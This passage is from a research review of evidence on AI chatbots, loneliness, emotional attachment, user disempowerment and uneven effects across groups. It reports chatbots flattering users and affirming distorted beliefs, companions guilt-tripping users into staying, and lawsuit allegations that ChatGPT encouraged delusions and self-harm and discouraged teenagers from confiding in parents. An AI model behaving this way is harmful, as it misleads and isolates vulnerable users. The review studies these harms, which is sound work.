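Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, a chatbot, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). It fell as much among students who kept a journal as among those who texted Sam. The chatbot's one advantage over the journal was that students were in a less negative mood after using it. When the trial ended, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep going and those with a journal the least likely.

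Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners. But UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. Li thinks giving support may make people feel they matter. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how much support students gave. A fellow student is also someone to sit next to in a lecture, or a way to meet others.

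De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The meeting did give the human partners an advantage. Memory probably matters less, since it made little difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The students also had plenty of people around them, and the team suggests that a chatbot might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

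The largest trial so far had less favourable results. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The group with daily conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the daily conversation group spent less time in person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

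This trial fills the main gap in the MIT and OpenAI study because it chose at random who had regular personal conversations with AI. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), shows that the researchers had also planned to look at real-life contact as well as feelings, so they did not stumble on the increase in dinners eaten alone.

However, a trial with 12,000 people can detect changes too small for any one of them to notice, so the number of significant results is weak evidence of how serious the effect is. The control group also had no daily task. Anyone told to talk about personal matters every day for a month might dwell on their problems, and keeping a diary could have the same effect. Fréget himself suggests that the conversations may prolong rumination and leave people less inclined to go out. To separate the effect of AI from that of rumination, the trial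 would have needed a third group that kept a diary or talked to a friend.

The instruction to talk every day also differs from normal use, in which people talk to a chatbot when they want to. People who get nothing from it would normally stop, but in a trial they carry on. The results therefore apply best to a policy of recommending chatbots to the general public as a remedy for loneliness, which now looks unwise.

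Some trials do report benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which students with a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely, reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students who got nothing. Some of the improvement may come from taking part in something that was supposed to help. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. People tend to join such programmes when they are loneliest, and many would have improved without the chatbot.

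Differences between the products may explain part of the disagreement. A companion built to improve wellbeing can encourage students to join a club, while a general chatbot may just continue the conversation. No trial has yet compared the two directly over several weeks, and the studies also differ in the type of user.

### Attachment or addiction

Psychologists have two explanations for why someone would keep wanting a chatbot. It could be addiction, in which the desire no longer depends on enjoyment. Or it could be attachment, the kind of bond that infants have with parents and adults have with partners, close friends and pets.

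De Freitas argues that users form attachment bonds with AI companions. He identifies four markers of such a bond: people try to stay close to the other party, feel distress at separation, turn to it for comfort, and draw on it for the confidence to do other things. He finds all four among users of AI companions. In one survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, though less than the death of a pet.

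Kirk and colleagues took their test for dependence from addiction research, but they do not claim that chatbots work like drugs. A larger dose of most addictive substances strengthens dependence, but the strongest dose in their study put people off. People with severe addictions also keep using a substance despite serious harm, whereas the study found only a lack of benefit. They think heavy chatbot use is more likely to do damage by crowding out better activities, as too much time on a phone does.

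The two accounts are hard to tell apart because they rely on much of the same evidence. De Freitas treats sadness when the conversations end as a marker of attachment, while Kirk and colleagues treat it as a measure of wanting. Fading excitement does not distinguish the accounts either, since it is normal in a long marriage.

Kirk and colleagues reply that in a healthy relationship, people feel more understood as the excitement fades. In their trial, the feeling of being understood declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. But in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt slightly more understood over time, even though the chatbot retained nothing from one conversation to the next. The two trials used different models and questions, and everyone in the second trial discussed personal matters. Whether people come to feel more or less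 understood may therefore depend on the chatbot and on what they talk about.

The fourth marker is a better test, because a bond that gives people confidence should improve the rest of their lives. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for it is the most tentative. The finding that students felt closer to their university supports it, but the finding that French adults dined alone more often is evidence against it. Those adults used whatever AI tool they liked and may never have formed a bond with it, so the French result is stronger evidence against routine personal conversations with AI than against attachment.

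De Freitas also thinks that companions exploit people's instinct to look after others. A companion that says it will be lonely makes its user feel responsible for it, which gives them a second reason to stay. His own goodbye experiments offer little support for this, since guilt did not explain why people stayed. But he predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached, which nobody has yet tested in a trial.

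Which account is right affects what a company should do for someone who uses an app four hours a day. If the problem resembles addiction, a less engaging chatbot or a daily limit should help. If it is attachment, a sudden limit or change of personality could itself cause distress, and the company should keep the companion stable and stop it from guilt-tripping the user. Both could apply to the same person. We can't yet tell from the trials how common either is among established users, because participants got a new chatbot and lost access to it within weeks.

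## Usage records, surveys and case reports from deployed chatbots

People who have used a chatbot for months or years rarely take part in controlled trials, but they leave conversation logs, answer surveys, post on forums and sometimes go to court. This evidence is weaker than a trial at showing what a chatbot caused, but it covers long relationships and rare, severe harm.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

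Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has searched its own logs for conversations that could damage people's judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from a week in December 2025. It treats people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about their situation are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

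Transcripts seldom show what a user's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm a user's false belief that the government is plotting against him. A user might also rely on Claude to judge whether he is a good person, or leave a personal decision to it by sending whatever message it drafts.

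To protect privacy, the researchers had language models do most of the reading. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In a check, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation that wasn't severe. Haiku also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

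The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

Rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The 8% includes moderate cases, such as a user who regularly asks Claude what to do about a partner, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.076%.

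In these conversations, Claude seldom invented facts but more often agreed too firmly with what users already suspected, especially about what other people were thinking. In some conversations it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said the user should leave. Other users came back dozens of times for the next romantic message, with instructions on how many hours to wait before sending it. Users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts and seldom objected to them, so the pattern looks more like sycophancy than a chatbot pursuing its own goal.

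Conversations with signs of actual harm were rarer than those with severe potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it and made comments like "it wasn't me".

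Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. But the rating model could also have overcounted, because it saw only the transcript and could have mistaken a true story about a hostile colleague for a delusion.

### Rising rates and high ratings

The researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

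The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual rather than sudden. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't fully explain it either, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Claude may also have made fewer obvious mistakes, so that fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger share of those rated.

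Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with each kind of disempowerment potential, as the argument about training for approval would predict. Even conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were rated better than average. Ratings were far below average only where users had acted on Claude's advice or accepted its moral verdicts and showed signs of harm, often including regret. Users therefore seem to rate harmful conversations poorly only when they notice the harm. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of something else in it.

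Sharma and colleagues then tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models shared this preference. They had Claude write 32 answers for each of 360 invented conversations and picked the ones the reward model scored highest. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. That training may have removed most of the users' bias towards being told what to think, but it did not create a bias in the other direction.

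### What 0.15% means at ChatGPT's scale

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) bears more directly on dependence. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company looked for people who seemed exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. This criterion is narrower than liking the chatbot or using it a lot, but it doesn't test whether people's desire to use the chatbot has outgrown their enjoyment of it.

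ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. By September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users, and the same rate would give 1.8 million. The rate may well have changed, since OpenAI has replaced its models and the newer users may be more casual. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported 900 million weekly users but no new figure for attachment.

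The estimate is also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI warns that its system has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are really attached in this way, and that the system catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 110 of the others. It would report 150 users, or 0.15%. Nearly three quarters of its flags would be false alarms, even though it misjudged only about 1 in 900 ordinary users. If the system instead raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the same reported 0.15% would mean a true rate of 0.3%.

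A weekly figure also misses attached users who happen to show no signs of attachment that week. If attached users showed signs in only one week out of four, their actual number would be four times the weekly figure.

### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

Researchers also use surveys because logs rarely show how people are doing outside their chatbot conversations. In the year-long study of loneliness and chatbot use mentioned earlier, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their paper in *Psychological Science*. In each survey, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially in the past four months, for company, regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

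The surveys were four months apart, so Folk and Dunn could see which change came first. People who felt isolated or less connected went on to use chatbots more, but more chatbot use predicted later loneliness on only one of the study's two measures.

Folk and Dunn's survey also covered breakups, moves and other major events, none of which predicted more chatbot use later. This makes it less likely that such an event made the heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial both lonely and keen to chat, but a slow slide into depression could still have done so.

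Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four surveys, and we can't tell whether chatbots had a different effect on those who dropped out. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

### What companion users report

Some of the people most attached to AI say they are doing well. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) reanalysed a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially, three quarters of them with general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They used a statistical method to group people who gave similar answers. The table lists the groups from least to most bonded, with both ratings on seven-point scales.

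| Group | Share of users | Closeness and care felt through the AI | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as an object | 8.3% | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Practical and disengaged | 27.2% | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Practical and neutral | 22.2% | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Casually intimate | 35.9% | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Closely bonded | 6.5% | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The closely bonded group was the least lonely, which suggests that AI companionship doesn't always isolate people. But the group had only about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. Membership explained 34% of the variation in closeness and care, which is less surprising because the researchers formed the groups partly from answers about how close people felt to the AI.

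The survey took place at one point in time, so we can't tell whether the bond reduced loneliness or whether contented people bond more easily. It also included only current users, so it missed anyone who had quit after their companion made them miserable.

Even the closely bonded group did not, on average, believe that the AI could feel. The people who got the most companionship from AI were also the most motivated by its practical usefulness, so a company can't easily distinguish companions from tools by asking what people use them for.

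### What companion users' chats show

Chat histories can reveal things that users don't mention in a survey. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least three people read each conversation and marked signs of emotional overreliance, which the paper defines as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's independence.

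At least one sign of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but most of the signs were mild. The most widespread was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life as a spy, and the most frequent was sharing details of one's private life. In only five conversations, users said they had no need to talk to other people, and in only one, the user returned compulsively. About 60% of the messages with signs of overreliance came from five conversations, so the behaviour was concentrated in a few intense relationships.

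The readers found harm connected with the AI in 12 conversations, or 10.5%. Much of it was anger or sadness during the chat. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. More serious harm included growing dependence on the companion and loss of confidence in one's own judgement.

In one case, a woman credited her AI companion with keeping her alive and later said she felt guilty for not spending enough time with it. This is consistent with De Freitas's prediction that guilt works better on users who are already attached, but a single case can't show how common this is.

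The same conversations contain evidence of benefit. Another woman, whose stepfather was violating family boundaries, said that talking to her AI companion brought relief. The companion also encouraged her to seek help from people.

The sample doesn't represent companion users as a whole. Of 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to donate their chats, and those with the most sensitive chats may have refused. Among the 63 people whose messages had usable dates, the typical history covered only a couple of hours, though a few were much longer.

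### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for all users overnight, which makes it easier for researchers to compare users before and after. In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, De Freitas and colleagues studied two such changes. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after an Italian regulator raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI switched to GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold.

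*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) classified 54,861 posts from the Replika and ChatGPT forums on Reddit, written in the 30 days before and after each change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

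The mood changed suddenly after the updates, so they probably caused the change. The number of people who grieved is harder to estimate. If a forum had 1,000 posts a month and 130 were negative, 400 extra posts from upset users would raise the negative share to 38%, whether those users were a tenth of all customers or one in a thousand. Some of the anger may also have come from subscribers who had lost a feature they paid for. De Freitas notes that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and that the team measured language and did not diagnose anyone.

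He doesn't regard attachment to an AI as harmful in itself, since it can give people security and support, but he thinks it's dangerous because a company's decisions can hurt attached users. This makes it harder for developers to make a chatbot less sycophantic, because the users most affected by its flattery may also be the most distressed when it stops. Replika users reacted more strongly, but either the abrupt timing or the app's focus on intimacy could explain that, so the comparison can't show how much advance notice helps.

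### Lawsuits over delusions and suicide

Reports of the most severe harms come mainly from court filings. A complaint gives one side's account before a court has tested the evidence, so the claims below are allegations.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a mother says that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, withdrew from offline life and came to see a Character.AI chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center announced seven suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company rushed out GPT-4o without proper testing and that the chatbot isolated people from those close to them, encouraged delusions and acted as a "suicide coach". According to Fortune (2025), the suits claim that these harms affected even people with no earlier mental health problems.

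More suits followed in 2026. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* describes one by Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old woman who says long conversations with ChatGPT led to severe psychiatric problems and delusions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three further cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

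US states have sued too. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed suits under their consumer protection laws.

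Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports the eight states' claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. The states allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) adds Arizona's allegation that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities.

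Eight states made the same accusation, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their suits, used the same lawyers and included long identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight separate findings, and their number is better evidence of political concern than of how often the harm occurs.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, but concedes that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI told Levy that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. That average is compatible with serious overuse by a few. For example,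 if 98% spent ten minutes a day on ChatGPT and 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement on the earlier private suits because many circumstances are "not reflected in the initial filings". This is partly a legal defence, but it is also a fair point about evidence. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million people at the time, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of these users would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, or if it prevented more deaths than it caused.

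A death after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The content of the conversations is better evidence. If a transcript shows a chatbot talking a teenager out of telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts, that would be a serious failure even if he would have died anyway.

### Why the sources give such different pictures

Nguyen and colleagues found signs of overreliance in 63.2% of companion conversations, more than 400 times OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment. Much of the difference comes from how the two were defined. If we count only conversations in which users claimed that the AI alone could meet their needs, the share falls to 4.4%, about 30 times OpenAI's figure. The remaining difference probably reflects who was in the sample and for how long. Unlike most ChatGPT users, companion users have chosen a product built for relationships,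 and a whole chat history gives more chances to find a sign than a single week does.

Usage records, surveys and case reports can also give different but accurate accounts of the same person. Suppose a man spends three months telling a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot agrees. In an analysis like Anthropic's, he would account for a few dozen severe conversations among millions, including some he gave a thumbs-up. In a survey, he might say that the chatbot is the only one who understands him and that he feels less lonely. If he then attacked a neighbour, lawyers might quote the worst exchanges at length in a lawsuit.

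Each kind of evidence also depends on someone's choices. Companies decide what to look for in their logs and what to publish, and lawyers decide which cases to bring and which passages to quote. Sharma and colleagues have published their rating instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own chatbots, which would at least make the rates comparable.

Most chats are private, so researchers outside the companies have few ways to check what happens in them. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is studying court documents for this reason. Unlike percentages, these documents can show step by step how a relationship with a chatbot went wrong. But they cover only relationships that are alleged to have ended badly. To learn which early signs predict harm, the team would also need chats from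 people who started out the same way and weren't harmed.

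## Evidence that effects differ between groups of people

The average effect of a chatbot can be positive even when it harms one group of users. Suppose 90% of users gain 3 points on a wellbeing scale and 10% lose 7. The average change is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 7 = 2, so a trial that measured only the average would show a benefit. Effects can differ between groups because some use AI more, some are more strongly affected by the same conversation, or the system works less well for some.

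### Who turns to AI

Young people use chatbots far more than old people. In a study of moral dilemmas, *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 47 of 56 younger adults (84%) had used a language model, compared with 9 of 74 older adults (12%). If every user faced the same risk, the younger group would suffer about seven times as much harm per person. The two groups trusted AI about equally, so distrust doesn't seem to explain why so few of the older adults had used a language model.

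The UK survey by Kirk and colleagues, which asked about using chatbots for company and emotional support rather than about having tried one, found a smaller gap between young and old.

Lonely people also seem to be more exposed. De Freitas cites a sample of companion users in which 90% were lonely, a much higher share than among comparable students. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a personal, relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analyses users' own stories of addiction, in which loneliness came up 23 times as a factor in addiction to companion-like chatbots. One user had moved away, lost touch with people and felt loved by the chatbot.

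Such stories leave out lonely people who used a chatbot and were fine, so they can't show how risky it is to be lonely. But they fit the year-long survey by Folk and Dunn, in which people who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more.

Poor access to care probably also leads people to use chatbots. Someone who faces a six-month wait for a therapist can open a chatbot the same evening. But people without care may also be poorer or more isolated, so a survey would have to measure income and isolation as well as access to show that poor access itself increases chatbot use.

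### Careful thinkers and self-rated experts

Some people may be easier to sway than others in the same conversation. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in three experiments with US undergraduates (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). The students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability. They then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about ten traits that might make people easier to persuade.

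Need for cognition, a tendency to put effort into thinking things through, was the trait that mattered most. For each standard deviation a student scored above average on it, the chatbot's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points. For example, if the chatbot persuaded 70% of average students, it would persuade about 66% of those who scored one standard deviation higher.

This result is fairly solid but not certain. The questionnaire predicted little within any single experiment, and the link appeared only when the researchers pooled all three. They also tested ten traits. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, need for cognition still predicted how far students' confidence shifted, but narrowly missed significance for whether they changed their answer.

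Students who rated their knowledge of a subject higher answered more questions correctly at the start, but they were no harder to talk out of their answers. On probability questions, they were slightly easier to persuade, though that could be chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent, detailed argument takes a willingness to work through it, which knowledge alone doesn't supply. However, only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about how experts such as physics professors would do.

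Learning the correct answers made more difference than need for cognition. In the third experiment, a chatbot that had been wrong every time still won 48% of the final conversations when students never learned the correct answers, compared with 21% when they learned the answer after each conversation. That 27-point gap is about seven times the effect of one standard deviation in need for cognition. People who ask a chatbot about a friend or partner rarely find out the correct answer, so they mostly lack this protection, however carefully they think.

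Being good at spotting manipulation may not protect people much. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), participants who were better at recognising misinformation flagged a chatbot's manipulative tactics slightly more often, but went along with the chatbot about as much as the others did. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a 15-minute exercise made people harder for an AI to persuade. Their self-rated AI literacy and trust did not explain the improvement, so these ratings are a poor way to identify who needs protecting.

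### Age, gender and loneliness

Several studies looked for differences between groups and found none. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), neither age nor gender significantly affected whether people preferred an advert written by AI to one written by a person, though age strongly affected how well people could tell the two apart. As with the manipulative tactics, recognising the influence and resisting it seem to be separate abilities.

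*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested whether Replika affects lonely people more. The researchers randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika or do something else. According to De Freitas, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But participants who wanted to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with people.

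This pattern didn't appear in the control group, which counts against the idea that these participants report larger effects of everything. The pattern is still weaker evidence than the overall result, because the researchers could assign people to use Replika but not to see it as human.

Differences between other groups, such as women and men in the MIT and OpenAI trial or countries in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, may have causes other than differences in susceptibility.

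Comparing groups that all get the same message can also mislead, because a chatbot can adapt what it writes to the reader. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes experiments in which AI-written political adverts worked slightly better when they matched the reader's personality. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), models asked to write persuasive text for different audiences also adapted it to age and gender. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 wrote most forcefully for people aged 45 to 64, and a Mistral model for older people. So one chatbot might push a 70-year-old harder than another does, even if 70-year-olds are no easier to persuade than anyone else.

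Most of this research also covers a narrow range of people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for larger samples and more participants from outside rich Western countries.

### How large a trial has to be

Null results by age or gender are weak evidence that groups respond alike, because most trials are too small to compare them. Suppose a trial splits *N* people equally between a chatbot and a control condition, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect, which measures how far chance typically throws off the estimate, is

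2σ/√*N*.

Now divide the same people into two equal groups, such as those under and over 40. Each group has half as many people, so the standard error of the effect within it is √2 times as large. Subtracting one group's effect from the other's combines two such errors, which multiplies the standard error by √2 again. The result is

4σ/√*N*,

or twice the standard error of the average effect.

The difference in effect between two equally sized groups has twice the standard error of the average effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people. If 1,000 participants are enough to detect the average effect, detecting a difference of the same size between the groups takes 4,000, and detecting one half as large takes 16,000. If one group is only 10% of the sample, detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about 11,000.

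Researchers sometimes test each group separately instead of testing the difference between groups, which can lead them to report a false difference. Suppose a chatbot raises women's scores by 3 points and men's by 2, each with a standard error of 1.2. Only the effect for women is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is 1 point with a standard error of 1.7, so chance could easily have produced it.

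### The same request in different dialects

Audits can detect poor service more easily than trials can detect susceptibility, because an auditor can send a chatbot the same request in many forms without recruiting anyone. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used software to convert Amazon's published example questions into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They also made versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typos. They entered all 720 prompts into the app by hand.

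Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the same questions in standard American English. Much of this came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do. When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6% wrong (6 of 108). When the question left it out, as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 69% wrong (25 of 36), because it searched for other products instead of answering.

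This failure should be fairly easy to fix, since developers could train the assistant on the missing verb. It also matters less in shopping than it would in advice about a violent partner. Harvey and colleagues review an earlier experiment that is closer to social dialogue. Researchers sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts in ten varieties of English, and native speakers judged the replies to less prestigious varieties to be more condescending, demeaning and stereotyped.

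Harvey and colleagues are more sceptical of another well-known experiment, in which models associated tweets in African American English with less prestigious jobs and with crime. Online workers produced the comparison tweets by rewriting the originals in standard English, but they often cleaned up the language too. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swear words than the rewrite, so the models may have been reacting partly to the swearing. Software that changes only the grammar avoids this problem, though its output may not match how real speakers write.

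Typos made the answers worse, especially in the less prestigious dialects. People with less schooling and people writing in a second language probably make more typos, so they may get worse answers. But the audit varied the text, not the writer, so it can't show how large that effect is.

### Writing suggestions that assume an American writer

A writing assistant may save people time and still serve them badly. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English: one each about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

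The assistant's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Those who received suggestions wrote more about sweets, presents and family gatherings, which are accurate but could describe many festivals.

The researchers measured how similar the texts were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everyone did. To measure each group's shift, the researchers compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who didn't, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who didn't. The suggestions moved Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 standard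 deviations closer to unaided Indian writing.

The suggestions changed more than which food or festival people wrote about. A program trained to identify the writer's country from the email to the boss was right 83% of the time without suggestions and 60% with them, not far above the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

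The evidence is weaker than the published p-values imply, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent even though they all come from 118 people.

Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the assistant helped Americans more, but this depends on how they measured help. Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, which was not a significant difference. Americans gained more speed per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted more suggestions to save a similar amount of time, and edited them in slightly more of the tasks.

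Less biased suggestions might not fully solve the problem, because writers bring habits of their own. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people wrote short stories, some with single-word suggestions that always followed a gender stereotype or always went against it. In some scenarios, such as a story about a president, suggestions that went against the stereotype led people to write more anti-stereotypical stories. But people rejected these suggestions more often, and anti-stereotypical stories did not outnumber stereotypical ones in any scenario.

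### Minority opinions in summaries

AI mediators could similarly harm people with unusual opinions. On average, the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group, but simpler summaries represent them less well.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question from people in the US and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Each model summarised the opinions. A smaller model trained on human ratings then scored how well the summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

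All the models represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. When the researchers split the opinions at random instead, the gap nearly vanished, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain it.

The scores are rough, with a correlation with human ratings of only about 0.48, although no general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge did better than about 0.20. People who thought they were in the minority also tended to sound unsure, and it is hard to judge whether a summary captures a vague opinion. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how clearly people wrote.

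In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates and checked how much of each speech the summaries kept. The Claude models represented people who spoke languages other than English less accurately, even when working from official English translations. Their summaries also included more from left-of-centre parties. The researchers measured accuracy with software that handles rarer languages less well, so they may have overestimated the language gap.

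A larger problem was that most of the models' summaries underrepresented people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't help. Summarising each speech separately and then combining the summaries did help, but the gaps between languages and parties remained. Instructing a model to be fair therefore doesn't remove the need to check who is missing from its summary.

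### Speaking for a junior colleague

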